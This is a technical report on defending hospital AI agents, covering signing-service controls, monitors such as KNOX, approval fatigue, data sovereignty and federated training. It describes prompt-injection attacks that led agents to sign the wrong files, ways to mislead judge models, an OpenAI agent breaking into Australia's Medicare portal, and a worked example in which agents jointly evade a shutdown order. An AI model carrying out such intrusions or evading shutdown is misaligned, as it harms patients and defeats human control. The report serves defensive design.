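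An HSM is not enough without the other layers, since 18 of the 108 signing attacks (about 17%) got a signature the operator hadn't asked for. In the key-reading attacks, moving the key out of an ordinary file does stop an agent from leaking it, because the agent has no key file to read.

The baseline rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks work in practice. The researchers told every model to follow all instructions, so that any protection would come from the signing service. They left out a fourth model, which obeyed the attacker only once in 48 trials. Such resistance is unstable, so a hospital that picked a model like that would still need the other layers. For one of the three included models, the attack success rate was 14.6%, but it had been 21.7% in an earlier run through a different hosting service.

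The zero is more reliable, at least for the attacks tested, because a hash comparison doesn't fail at random 2.6% of the time. It fails if the doctor commits the wrong document or if someone takes over the program that registers the hash, and the experiment covered neither case. The attack tests also used a software imitation of an HSM, although the service passed its own functional tests on a real security chip.

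The models completed all 20 legitimate tasks they attempted, but only ten of these ran with the protection on. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, so a hospital should run a longer trial before assuming that the checks never block real work.

Another experiment matters more for the referral agent, because nobody committed a hash. The attacker changed the descriptions of the agent's tools instead of the documents it read. Without the checks, two models signed the wrong file in 87% and 100% of trials. Requiring a person's approval reduced the rate to zero, but no person took part. The requests expired unanswered, and the researchers counted that as a block. The test software automatically approved requests in the legitimate tasks that needed approval. The experiment therefore shows that the service stops and waits for approval, but not that a busy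 doctor would refuse to sign the wrong file.

An attacker can mislead the judging model, so the guarantee depends on the committed hash or, without one, on the human. The judge blocks some crude attacks before they take up a doctor's time, and it adds about a second to each signature.

### KNOX and rules for every tool call

Agents can call other tools besides signing, and *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies checks to all of them. KNOX is designed as a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment in which regulators can observe an AI system before its release. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one such sandbox.

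KNOX turns each user request into a manifest before the agent acts. The manifest lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating-system functions those tools may use, the regulations that apply and any stopping conditions, such as a time limit. A monitor compares every action with the manifest and blocks those that don't match. KNOX records each action and the monitor's decision, and all of this runs inside a TEE. For Mrs Laurent, the manifest might allow the agent to open one record, draft one referral, request one signature and send the result to one heart clinic. The planted line would lead to an extra signature request, which the monitor would block.

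KNOX's main advantage over Sambrook and Sovio's service is that outsiders can check it. With their service, a heart clinic that receives a signed referral has to trust that the French hospital ran the five layers, and the prototype keeps its log in an ordinary file that an administrator could edit. KNOX uses attestation to produce evidence about the manifest, the monitor's decisions and the record, and several regulators can verify this evidence independently.

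However, a manifest can't contain the hash of a letter that doesn't exist yet. If the planted line led the agent to exaggerate Mrs Laurent's symptoms in the one permitted referral, the sequence of calls would look normal. KNOX checks more than the sequence, including who sends what kind of data to whom, but it uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with the regulations. Its threat model also excludes physical attacks, so an owner willing to open the server could forge its evidence with the methods described in the previous section.

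Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. They report that it detected unauthorised calls and that attestation added less than 1% to the running time. Both their results and Sambrook and Sovio's come from research prototypes.

The two designs could work together. The hospital's HSM could accept requests only from a signing service that has passed attestation. The service could require both a manifest that permits the call and a hash that a doctor has approved. An administrator who turned off the checks would then lose access to the key.

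### Deciding what the agent may sign

The hospital has to decide which acts need a signature at all. Reading a record or drafting a letter doesn't, because nobody outside relies on the result. A signature is useful where another party will act on it, or where a mistake is hard to reverse. The rules might look like this:

| Act | Approval | Limit in the signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a referral | None | No signature available |
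| Send a letter the doctor wrote | The doctor commits its hash in advance | One signature per hash |
| Send a referral the agent wrote | The doctor reads and approves the exact draft | One signature per approval, 60 a day |
| Book a taxi for a patient | None | €80 per trip, €1,500 a day |
| Add a clinic or raise a limit | Two managers, with their own keys | The agent can't request it |

The signing service has to enforce these limits, because a prompt injection can override anything in the agent's instructions. It should also cap each agent's daily total across sessions. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, a session lasted five minutes and allowed 15 signatures, so an agent that opened a new session each time the old one expired could still get 180 signatures an hour, or 4,320 a day.

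Very short sessions also cause failures. When 20 agents shared one TPM, the small security chip found in many computers, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, mostly because the chip was so slow that sessions expired while agents waited. The hospital should measure how long its HSM takes to sign at the busiest hour before choosing an expiry time.

Products on sale often leave it to users to set limits on the agent, and users who don't know they need a limit are unlikely to set one. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency on a customer's account. The service has no built-in loss limit, so customers have to set limits on a subaccount. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a similar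 tool that relies on rules the user defines.

Each agent should have its own key to identify itself to the signing service. If the hospital later adds an agent for cancer referrals and that agent starts behaving oddly, staff can block its key while heart referrals continue. With a shared key, they would have to stop both agents, and the log wouldn't show which one had made a request.

People also need keys separate from the agent's. Sambrook and Sovio point out that ordinary signing software connects directly to the HSM and skips all the other layers. If a doctor's software and the agent's signing service used the same key, an agent that could run commands on the doctor's computer could call the doctor's software instead of the signing service. An auditor can test for this by logging in with the agent's account and trying to get a signature by every route except the official one.

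### Two thefts with valid signatures

Anyone who can get a signature from a cryptocurrency exchange's wallet can take the money in it, so exchanges have dealt with this problem for longer than hospitals have. Two of the largest thefts on record involved valid signatures, and neither company's investigation found a stolen wallet key.

The people who approved the Bybit transfer in 2025 were authorized to sign it, but thieves had altered the web interface they used. It showed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, while the transaction they signed changed the program controlling a company wallet and gave the thieves control of it. Investigators hired by Bybit traced the alteration to the interface's supplier, Safe, where the thieves had taken over a developer's computer.

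So human approval is not enough if the approvers can't see what they are signing. A committed hash would have helped only if somebody had built the transaction on a separate system and computed the hash there, because a hash from the altered interface would have matched the thieves' transaction. In the hospital, the doctor should therefore read the referral on a device that the agent can't control, and that device should compute the hash from the same bytes it displays.

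Binance lost far more on 29 October 2026, about $6.3 billion. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* said that the attacker may have used an engineer's laptop to reach a service container, a packaged program on the company's servers, and submitted withdrawals from there. The company had found no evidence that a private key had leaked. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), which relays an analysis by the security firm Blockaid, said that the thieves had a copy of a wallet's key. Blockchain records can't show which account is right, because a signature looks the same whether a thief made it with a stolen key or got the owner's system to make it. Binance's account is probably the better one because the company can see its internal records, though it also has a reputation to protect.

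*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's fuller report. The attackers infected one engineer's computer in June. In September they tricked another engineer into downloading malware as part of a sham job interview. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs for Binance's wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

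In the timeline, the attackers use the AI tool only to get from one engineer's computer to two others, although Constantin's opening sentence says they used it to take control of the wallets. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among several techniques. *Binance Hack*, an Onchain Diary blog post with the most detailed timeline, says the company's report doesn't explain how the attackers used the tool. There is no public evidence that an AI agent requested any of the signatures. The theft instead suggests that an AI tool with access to several engineers' machines can lead an attacker to a signing key, even if nobody meant to give the tool signing authority.

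The signing service was the confused deputy. It signed for a container that had valid credentials but that the attackers had deployed with a token from an engineer's computer. Onchain Diary reports that the wallet at the centre of the theft used multi-party computation, which is closely related to threshold signing. Splitting the key did not prevent the theft, apparently because the devices that held the parts all acted on requests from the same service.

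Limits on the number of signatures wouldn't have helped much either. In one part of the attack, 50 signing transactions gave a program controlled by the thieves partial rights over a wallet. A single transaction then moved about $2.5 billion, according to FintecDaily. A signing service should therefore limit the amount and type of each transaction as well as the number of transactions. If an exchange never needs to give outside programs rights over its wallets, its signing service can refuse every such request.

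Even a limit on the amount has to leave room for normal business. On 1 November, when customers were withdrawing heavily, Binance paid out $4.649 billion in nine and a half hours, or about $490 million an hour. If the signing service had capped withdrawals at $500 million an hour, the thieves could still have taken about $1.9 billion in the 3 hours and 51 minutes before their last transfer. A tighter cap, with human approval required for anything above it, would have saved more money but delayed honest customers on busy days.

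A committed request would have been a better defence. Binance could have recorded each customer's withdrawal request in a separate system and let the signing service sign only transactions that matched a recorded request. The attackers would then have had to break into that system too. Similarly, the hospital's signing service can check that each referral matches an appointment that a doctor entered in a system the agent can't write to.

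### Approval fatigue

If every uncertain request goes to a person, that person may stop reading them. Sambrook and Sovio, citing Google DeepMind researchers' classification of attacks, say an attacker can deliberately cause this approval fatigue by flooding the approver with requests. They acknowledge that their prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach the operator.

The French hospital could run into this without any attacker. If the agent prepares 300 referrals a day and a careful reading takes two minutes, the doctors spend ten hours a day on approvals. They will probably start to skim, especially if the first thousand referrals were fine.

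Repeated attempts make a small error rate dangerous. Suppose a doctor approves a bad referral 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. An attacker who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. If the service suspends the agent after two refusals, the chance falls to about 10%. An attacker could then get the agent suspended by deliberately triggering refusals, but that is easier to recover from than a bad referral, because the hospital can write referrals by hand for an afternoon but can't easily recall one that a clinic has acted on.

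The number of approval requests also matters. If a doctor has already written the letter, a committed hash removes the need for another approval. Low-value actions such as booking a taxi can go through without approval under a spending limit. For other requests, the screen should highlight anything unusual, such as a clinic the hospital has never used, and show where in the record each claim comes from. A button that approves 40 referrals at once would undo most of the benefit of these measures.

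The hospital can also measure how carefully its doctors read referrals. Airport security services test their screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of ordinary bags. Similarly, the hospital could add a few deliberately wrong referrals to the queue each month and set the signing service to refuse them whatever the doctor decides. If doctors approve many of these, the hospital should reduce the number of requests before it adds a second approver, who would be reading the same long queue.

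## Keeping data and its keys in one region

The referral agent has to read a patient's record before it can draft anything, so each request carries medical data from the patient store to a model. Suppose the German hospital rents its patient store from an American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt, and runs the model on the same company's machines when its own 50 are busy. The hospital's managers would like to tell patients that their records stay in Germany, but first they have to find out where copies of the records go and who can open them.

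### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

A hospital can arrange data residency, the storage of data in a chosen place, through an ordinary contract by selecting a cloud provider's Frankfurt region. Localisation is a legal ban on taking data out of a country. Australia's My Health Records Act bars the operators of the national health-record system from holding or processing records abroad. German law is less strict: since 2024, section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code has allowed hospitals to put health data in a cloud in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, or in a country whose privacy protection the European Commission considers adequate. The company that processes the data must also have an office in Germany. Managers who promise that records will stay in Germany are therefore promising more than this law requires.

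Esposito, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sovereign-by-Design* that sovereignty goes beyond ownership and location to the power to determine how a technology behaves over time. The earlier example of records in Warsaw showed residency without sovereignty. The reverse is also possible. A hospital's encrypted backup in Virginia is not resident in Germany, but nobody in Virginia can read it if the hospital has the only key.

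Neither residency nor control keeps data confidential while a computer is processing it. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hospital running a model on its own premises can have both while its system administrators can still read every prompt.

### Tracing one request

The hospital can work through the problem in this order:

1. Classify the data. Identifiable records need the strictest rules, while invented teaching cases can go almost anywhere.
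2. Follow one real request and write down every copy it leaves behind.
3. Choose a region for storage and a region for processing. These are separate settings, and many services fix only where they store data.
4. Decide where the keys are, who can use them, and which courts can order those people to do so.
5. Test the arrangement, including what happens when something breaks.

For the second step, suppose a doctor asks the agent to refer Herr Brandt to a kidney specialist. The database never leaves Frankfurt, but the request produces several other copies:

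| Copy | What it contains | Does it commonly leave the region? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The doctor's request and the agent's instructions | Yes, if the model service uses any free machine |
| Retrieved record | Herr Brandt's history, pasted into the prompt | Yes, with the prompt |
| Embedding | A list of numbers that represents the record's meaning, used for search | Yes, if a separate service computes it |
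| Cache | Intermediate results that speed up follow-up questions | Only if the prompt did, since it stays near the machine that ran the model |
| Log | The prompt, the answer and the time | Yes, often to a central logging or abuse-monitoring service |
| Backup | The patient store, and sometimes the logs | Sometimes, if the operator keeps a copy in a second region |
| Telemetry | Error reports and performance figures, occasionally with fragments of memory | Yes, often to the software supplier's home country |
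| Support access | Whatever an engineer can see on the screen | Yes, without any file moving |

Embeddings can expose the text they were made from, though engineers may treat them as harmless because a person can't read them. For *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. It recovered, word for word, 92% of passages about 32 tokens long, and it also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. The hospital should keep embeddings in the same region as the records they came from and encrypt them the same way.

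Data in system logs and data shared with technical support are often the last to be kept in the region. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, covered customers' main data from January 2023. Microsoft added the personal data in system logs a year later, and the data customers share with technical support in February 2025.

### Testing the routes that requests rarely take

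Under the residency rule proposed by Kakkad and colleagues, the scheduler may send a request only to a machine in a region approved for that request. They want operators to check the rule during retries, machine failures, automatic expansion, log collection, monitoring and emergency fallback, because it must hold even when something goes wrong. If no approved machine is free, the request should wait, go to an approved substitute or fail.

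If the hospital sends 2,000 requests a day and the service retries only 0.5% of them in Virginia, ten patients' records still leave Europe every day.

The formula comes from a team at XDC Network, which is promoting the distributed computing system described in the paper. The team offers zero violations as a hypothesis to test, not as a result. But the hospital can test its own system without relying on theirs:

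- Create a fictional patient with a unique name, send a request about him, and search every log, backup and supplier's dashboard for the name a day later.
- Switch off the Frankfurt model service and send another request. It should wait or fail, and no machine outside the approved region should answer.
- Open a support ticket and check from which country the engineer connects.
- Disable the key to the patient store and time how long the records stay readable.

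The third test needs the supplier's cooperation, because the hospital may see only that someone from the supplier logged in. So the hospital's contract should require the supplier to report the country of each login.

### Four ways to hold the key

Cloud providers usually encrypt stored data with keys they manage themselves. This protects a hospital's records if someone steals a disk, but the provider can still decrypt them whenever it chooses or a court orders it to.

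With a customer-managed key in the provider's HSM, the hospital creates the key, decides who may use it and can disable it. The provider's storage service still needs permission to use the key, or doctors couldn't open any records. A court may therefore be able to order the provider to open the records through software that already has access, without getting the key out of the HSM.

External key management puts the key in an HSM outside the provider's control. When the storage service needs Herr Brandt's record, it sends the record's wrapped data key to the hospital's HSM, which unwraps it and sends it back. The hospital can refuse, and it has its own log of every request. Google's version also includes a reason with each request, such as customer support or a government demand. The hospital can automatically refuse requests based on the reason, but it relies on Google to report that reason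 truthfully.

A refusal can take effect late, because providers often keep an unwrapped data key in memory to save time. If the provider keeps it for five minutes, the records stay readable for up to five minutes after the hospital refuses. The hospital also has to keep its HSM running. An HSM that works 99.9% of the time leaves doctors without records for almost nine hours a year. A second HSM that fails independently would cut this to about half a minute a year, though a shared network fault could still stop both.

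Double encryption encrypts the data twice, with different keys. It adds little protection if the provider holds both keys, but it is much stronger if the hospital does the first encryption on its own machines before uploading anything and never shares that key. Microsoft's Double Key Encryption protects documents this way, with Microsoft holding one key and the customer holding the other. Because Microsoft can't open the documents, its search tools and Copilot assistant can't use them either.

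| Arrangement | Who can read the stored data | Who can cut off access | When a model needs readable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The hospital and the provider | The provider | The provider decrypts them on its machine |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's HSM | The hospital, and the provider's software while the policy allows it | Either one | The provider's software uses the key, and the data are readable on its machine |
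| Key outside the provider | The hospital, and the provider while it has an unwrapped data key | Either one | The hospital approves the request, and the data are then readable on the provider's machine |
| Double encryption with one key only at the hospital | The hospital | Either one | The hospital has to decrypt them, so the model runs on its machines or the protection ends |

Keeping the key outside the provider lets the hospital refuse requests to use it and gives the hospital a record of each use, but it doesn't hide the data from a provider that also runs the model. While the model processes Herr Brandt's history, the text is in the memory of the provider's machine. A TEE can reduce that exposure, within the limits described earlier, or the hospital can have the computation run where the data is stored.

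The German hospital could use double encryption for archives and backups, which no model needs to read, and process identifiable records only on its own 50 machines. When those machines are busy, a referral can usually wait a few minutes. External keys suit data that the cloud company's software has to open but the hospital may want to withdraw later.

No arrangement in the table prevents the provider from closing the hospital's account. After a closure, the hospital could still use its data only if it had a copy somewhere else and a key that works there.

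### An American order for records in Frankfurt

In 2013 American prosecutors served a warrant on Microsoft for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court agreed with it in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. Its main provision, section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

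An American provider therefore can't refuse an order just because the data is in Frankfurt. The Act doesn't let officials search foreign records at will, and prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of an account. It also doesn't create any new power to make a provider decrypt data, so it still matters who holds the key. If an order conflicts with the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as the UK and Australia do, the provider can ask a court to cancel it. For other countries, the court can weigh the competing national interests under older legal principles.

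The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the same disclosure. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although the regulation also permits transfers on other grounds. A provider can thus face punishment in the United States for refusing an order and a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for obeying it. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, to guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent. The director said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

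A European-owned provider that also operates abroad can still face foreign orders for its customers' data. In September 2025 a judge in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data from servers in France, the UK and Australia.

The GDPR also has general rules for sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A hospital can send data to a country that the Commission has found adequate. Otherwise, it usually needs a safeguard such as standard contract clauses and has to check whether the other country's surveillance laws defeat it. The EU's Court of Justice set out that duty in its *Schrems II* judgment of 2020. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, then explained when encryption can fill the gap. Its Recommendations 01/2020,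 in the final version of June 2021, accept encrypted storage abroad if:

- the exporter encrypts the data before sending them;
- the algorithm can withstand the foreign authorities' code-breaking resources for as long as the data must stay secret;
- properly maintained software implements the algorithm correctly;
- the exporter manages the keys reliably, from their creation to their withdrawal;
- only the exporter controls the keys, or someone it trusts in the EEA or in a country with equivalent protection.

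A backup in Virginia encrypted with a key held in the German hospital's HSM could meet all five conditions, but a language model there could not, because it needs the records in readable form. For cloud services that need readable data, the board said it could not think of an effective technical measure where the foreign authorities' powers go too far. Its recommendations predate TEEs on GPUs, so a hospital can't assume that regulators would accept attested processing.

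The board also counts remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer, such as when an engineer there views records stored in Frankfurt. The support row in the earlier table therefore matters legally as well as technically.

These conditions matter less for the United States now. In July 2023 the Commission found protection adequate for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025. But the Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. A hospital that already meets the board's conditions wouldn't have to rebuild its backups if the current arrangement ended.

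### European sovereign clouds in late 2026

The Privacy Framework deals with transfers but does not remove concerns about depending on foreign providers. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA), a proposed regulation dated 3 June 2026, acknowledges that these concerns remain. According to the Commission, three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed flat since.

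The American companies have responded with separate European services, which they still own. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, with EU-based staff, German subsidiaries and systems designed to keep running if the connection to the rest of Amazon fails. Microsoft offers a version in which European staff supervise remote access and customers can hold their own keys.

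France has gone further with SecNumCloud, a certificate from its cybersecurity agency ANSSI. It requires storage in the EU, limits foreign ownership and includes tests for immunity from foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that, in practice, French state projects with sensitive data have to use a certified service. S3NS, which Thales controls, runs on Google's technology, and Bleu, from Orange and Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's. ANSSI has acknowledged that certification has limits for such companies, since they still depend on American technology. For instance, French ownership wouldn't protect S3NS if Google stopped supplying updates.

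CADA would extend parts of the French approach to the whole EU through four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), by lawyers at Covington, sets out the main requirements:

| Level | Main requirements | Could a US-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited flaws to a foreign government | Yes |
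| 2 | All operating staff in the EU; a cloud security certificate; measures to block foreign access and keep the service running | Yes, if the measures are good enough |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting certain conditions |
| 4 | Ownership in the EU with no exceptions; effective control over all the software | No |

Providers could assess themselves for level 1, while the higher levels would require an independent audit. According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, public buyers would have to choose at least level 1 for cloud services that they alone use. Governments could demand a higher level in some sectors, including healthcare, after a risk assessment. If the German hospital is public, its Frankfurt contract would therefore probably need level 1 and might need more.

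None of this binds the hospital yet. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on the push to reduce dependence on foreign clouds. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. The act would generally apply a year after entering into force, so late 2027 is the earliest plausible date. The certificate for level 2 doesn't exist yet.

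Buyers who want criteria now can use the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025. It scores a service on eight objectives, from legal exposure to environmental sustainability. The supply chain counts for 20% of the score, twice as much as control over data and AI.

Critics disagree about whether CADA goes too far. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that Europe can't realistically insulate itself from foreign chips and frontier models. ICLE would replace the ownership tests with safeguards such as customer-held keys and protection for data in use. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the draft to preserve the status quo instead of opening the market to European alternatives. ICLE's safeguards would make it harder for a foreign owner to read the data, but wouldn't stop the owner from ending the service. Ownership rules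 address the risk of losing the service, but only partly if the software still comes from abroad.

### Where AI developers store and process requests

A contract may guarantee that data is stored in Europe without specifying where the model runs. When OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025, eligible API customers could have requests processed in Europe with no content retained, while for ChatGPT Enterprise the offer covered stored content. In February 2026, Anthropic added a setting that let API customers choose where a model runs, but the options at launch were the United States or anywhere. Customers who wanted Claude to run in Europe could use Amazon's or Google's cloud.

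Cloud companies also define regions differently. Amazon's Bedrock service has an EU-wide setting that can send a request from Frankfurt to another EU country with free capacity, while the stored data stay in Frankfurt. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models offers processing anywhere in the world, within a zone such as the EU, or in one region. A hospital can use an EU-wide setting if it only needs to avoid transfers out of the EEA, but not if it has promised that records will stay in Germany.

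Ansari found that regional controls are common, so the hospital mostly needs to read the terms. It should ask separately about storage, processing, abuse monitoring and support, and check whether new models or features are exempt.

### The Medicare breach

An attacker on another continent can read data without moving the server that holds it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs such a case from emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

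The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

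The attack came through a public web page, so it would have worked the same way on a server in Canberra or Ohio. Encrypting the disk would probably not have helped either, because a server has to decrypt its own files to use them, and someone who controls the server can make it decrypt them. Patient records, and any credential that can unlock them, are better protected if they are kept off machines that answer requests from the public.

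The breach also went unreported for months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. An auditor who checked in July, and looked only at the server's location, would have found nothing wrong. The German hospital needs alerts for unusual commands and unusually large reads, wherever they come from.

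### Owning the machines but depending on others

A government can own a data centre and keep its legal powers, yet still lose control of what happens inside. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) defines capture as the failure of a declared control, such as the power to stop a program, when there is no independent way to restore it.

In a worked example by Sahoo and Shenk, civilian authorities order a high-risk program to stop. An AI agent that schedules work creates a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and another agent that keeps services running restarts it. Both act within their permissions. None of the five agents can defeat the order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system, without an experiment, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

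Their agents aren't foreign suppliers, but their test of independence is useful for suppliers too. A backup route is independent only if the systems it is meant to overrule can't change, block or revoke any part of it, including its login service, network, power and staff. Suppose a German state owns a data centre that uses an American company's software. The state lacks an independent route in each of these cases:

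- **Keys:** the machines need a key service abroad to decrypt their disks after a restart.
- **Updates:** the machines accept only updates signed by the supplier, so the state can't fix a serious flaw itself.
- **Orchestration:** the software that assigns work to machines uses a foreign login service, so local staff can't start or stop jobs when that service refuses them.

Keeping data and its keys in one region does not guarantee access to foreign AI models. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that a leading American model was suddenly suspended nine days after the Commission presented CADA. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July,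 so a customer that relied on them would have lost access for 19 days even if its records and all its keys were in Frankfurt.

The three hospitals run the model in their own buildings but have a similar weakness, because the developer's government could order the developer to withhold the keys to the model's weights. A hospital can look for such dependencies by blocking a test system's connections to all services outside the EU, restarting the system and noting what fails. It can then arrange a substitute for each failed service or accept the risk. For the referral agent, the substitute might be a weaker model with openly available weights, or doctors writing the letters themselves.

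### Separating the processing from the permission

*When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It* (Das, 2026) proposes letting data cross borders while keeping control over the effects of processing it. A "compute plane" of machines in any country processes the data, and a separately governed "authority plane" decides which results may take effect. For example, the hospital could rent machines in Virginia to draft a referral, but the machines couldn't send it to a clinic or copy the record to another region without permission from a system the hospital controls.

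Each proposed act takes effect only after a checkpoint at the exit verifies a permission for that act, destination and purpose. If the permission is missing, expired or already used, the checkpoint blocks the act. This resembles the committed hash in the agent's signing service, extended to data transfers. To avoid slowing every request, Das would do the lengthy checks in advance and only a short local check at release. The checkpoint would approve each transfer as a whole, not packet by packet.

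The design works only if data can't leave by a route that bypasses the checkpoint. Das lists file exports, storage replication and secondary gateways among the routes that would need the same checkpoint. Even a perfect checkpoint doesn't stop the operator in Virginia from reading a prompt in memory, so this approach can't replace encryption or a TEE for patient records. It also doesn't resolve the conflict between the CLOUD Act and the GDPR, since Das deliberately leaves open which country's law should prevail. Das also accepts that cryptography can't prove where a machine is and can only tie a permission to location evidence that someone has checked.

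Like Sharif's proposal for signed model records, this proposal is an individual Internet-Draft. It expires on 14 March 2027 unless Das renews it. The hospital could already apply the same idea to actions such as sending referrals, where it controls the signing key and the clinics check the signature.

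## Running training and analysis across federated clusters

The German, French and Polish hospitals each see too few cases of rare kidney disease to train the referral model well on them. Together they have 10,000 useful records, with 6,000 in Germany, 3,000 in France and 1,000 in Poland. Sending all the records to one place would raise all the questions about regions and keys from the previous section. Instead, each hospital can run the same program on its own records and send out only the resulting model updates or counts.

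### Federated learning, federated analysis and shared schedulers

People use "federated" for arrangements that protect quite different things. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the same model on its own data and shares the changes to the weights. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) recommends it for medical records, which many separate health systems hold and can't easily pool. In federated analysis, each site answers a question about its data, and a coordinator combines the answers. For example, the coordinator can find the average age of 10,000 patients across several hospitals if each hospital sends only the sum of its patients' ages and the number of patients.

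Other federations, such as Europe's public supercomputers, share only a scheduler, the software that decides where a job runs. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy the supercomputers, opened a common platform on 15 April 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026), users log in once to reach several supercomputers, apply for computing time and find software in a shared catalogue. But a French researcher who gets time on a Finnish machine still has to send the data to Finland.

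EuroHPC JU also oversees 19 AI Factories, which help start-ups and small firms use AI. It plans to add them to the platform in the second release, due in the last quarter of 2026 (Oster, *EuroHPC Federation Platform*). The first release was due by the end of March and came two weeks late. According to slides by Lanzanova (2026), the organisers had not yet decided how closely the platform would connect with other European federations, such as the European Open Science Cloud. So far, Europe has a shared way to access some of its supercomputers, but joint training across its AI clusters would need much more.

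For running models, Kakkad and colleagues also distinguish between sending each whole request to a different cluster, which a scheduler can do fairly easily, and splitting a single model across distant clusters, which is much harder because the parts have to exchange data constantly.

### One job, from request to release

Suppose the hospitals want to train an adapter, the small file of adjustments described earlier, to improve referrals for rare kidney diseases. They appoint a coordinator, which could be one of them or an outside organisation. At the French hospital, each round would go like this:

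1. **Request.** The coordinator sends the training program, the current adapter and a signed request that names the study and the records it needs.
2. **Admission.** The hospital checks the signature, the purpose and the dates. It also compares the program's hash with the version its staff approved.
3. **Local run.** The program trains the adapter on the 3,000 French records, on machines with no outside connection. Without that restriction, the program could simply send the records away.
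4. **Output check.** The hospital checks that the result has the expected size and format, that the changes are within an agreed limit and that there are no extra files.
5. **Release.** Only the update leaves, and the hospital logs its hash.
6. **Combination.** The coordinator combines the three updates and sends back a new adapter for the next round.

For federated analysis, the program computes a statistic in step 3, and the coordinator usually needs only one round.

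The developer has to agree as well, because the hospitals can't read the model's weights. It would add the training program to the software that can pass attestation. It should insist that training produce an adapter, since exporting a fully retrained copy of the 400 GB model would take the model's weights out of the protected machines.

Federated training doesn't require elaborate software. In *FedMann*, staff at two medical centres trained a model together by uploading and downloading files by hand. This is slow, but a person at each site has to act in every round, so either site can refuse at each one.

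### Permission as a signed token

The French hospital can check its own doctors' permissions in its own staff database. It can't do that for a coordinator in another country, and it may not want to rely on a login service that someone else runs. In March 2026, Fenoglio and Treleaven proposed a solution in *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design*. The hospital writes its permission into a signed token, and the coordinator presents the token with every request.

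The French hospital signs the token with its private key, and the other sites have the matching public key. The token also names the coordinator's public key. It might permit the coordinator to train on kidney records for study 12 between 1 February and 30 April, and to export only adapter updates. To use the token, the coordinator signs each request with its own private key, so someone who copies the token can't use it without that key.

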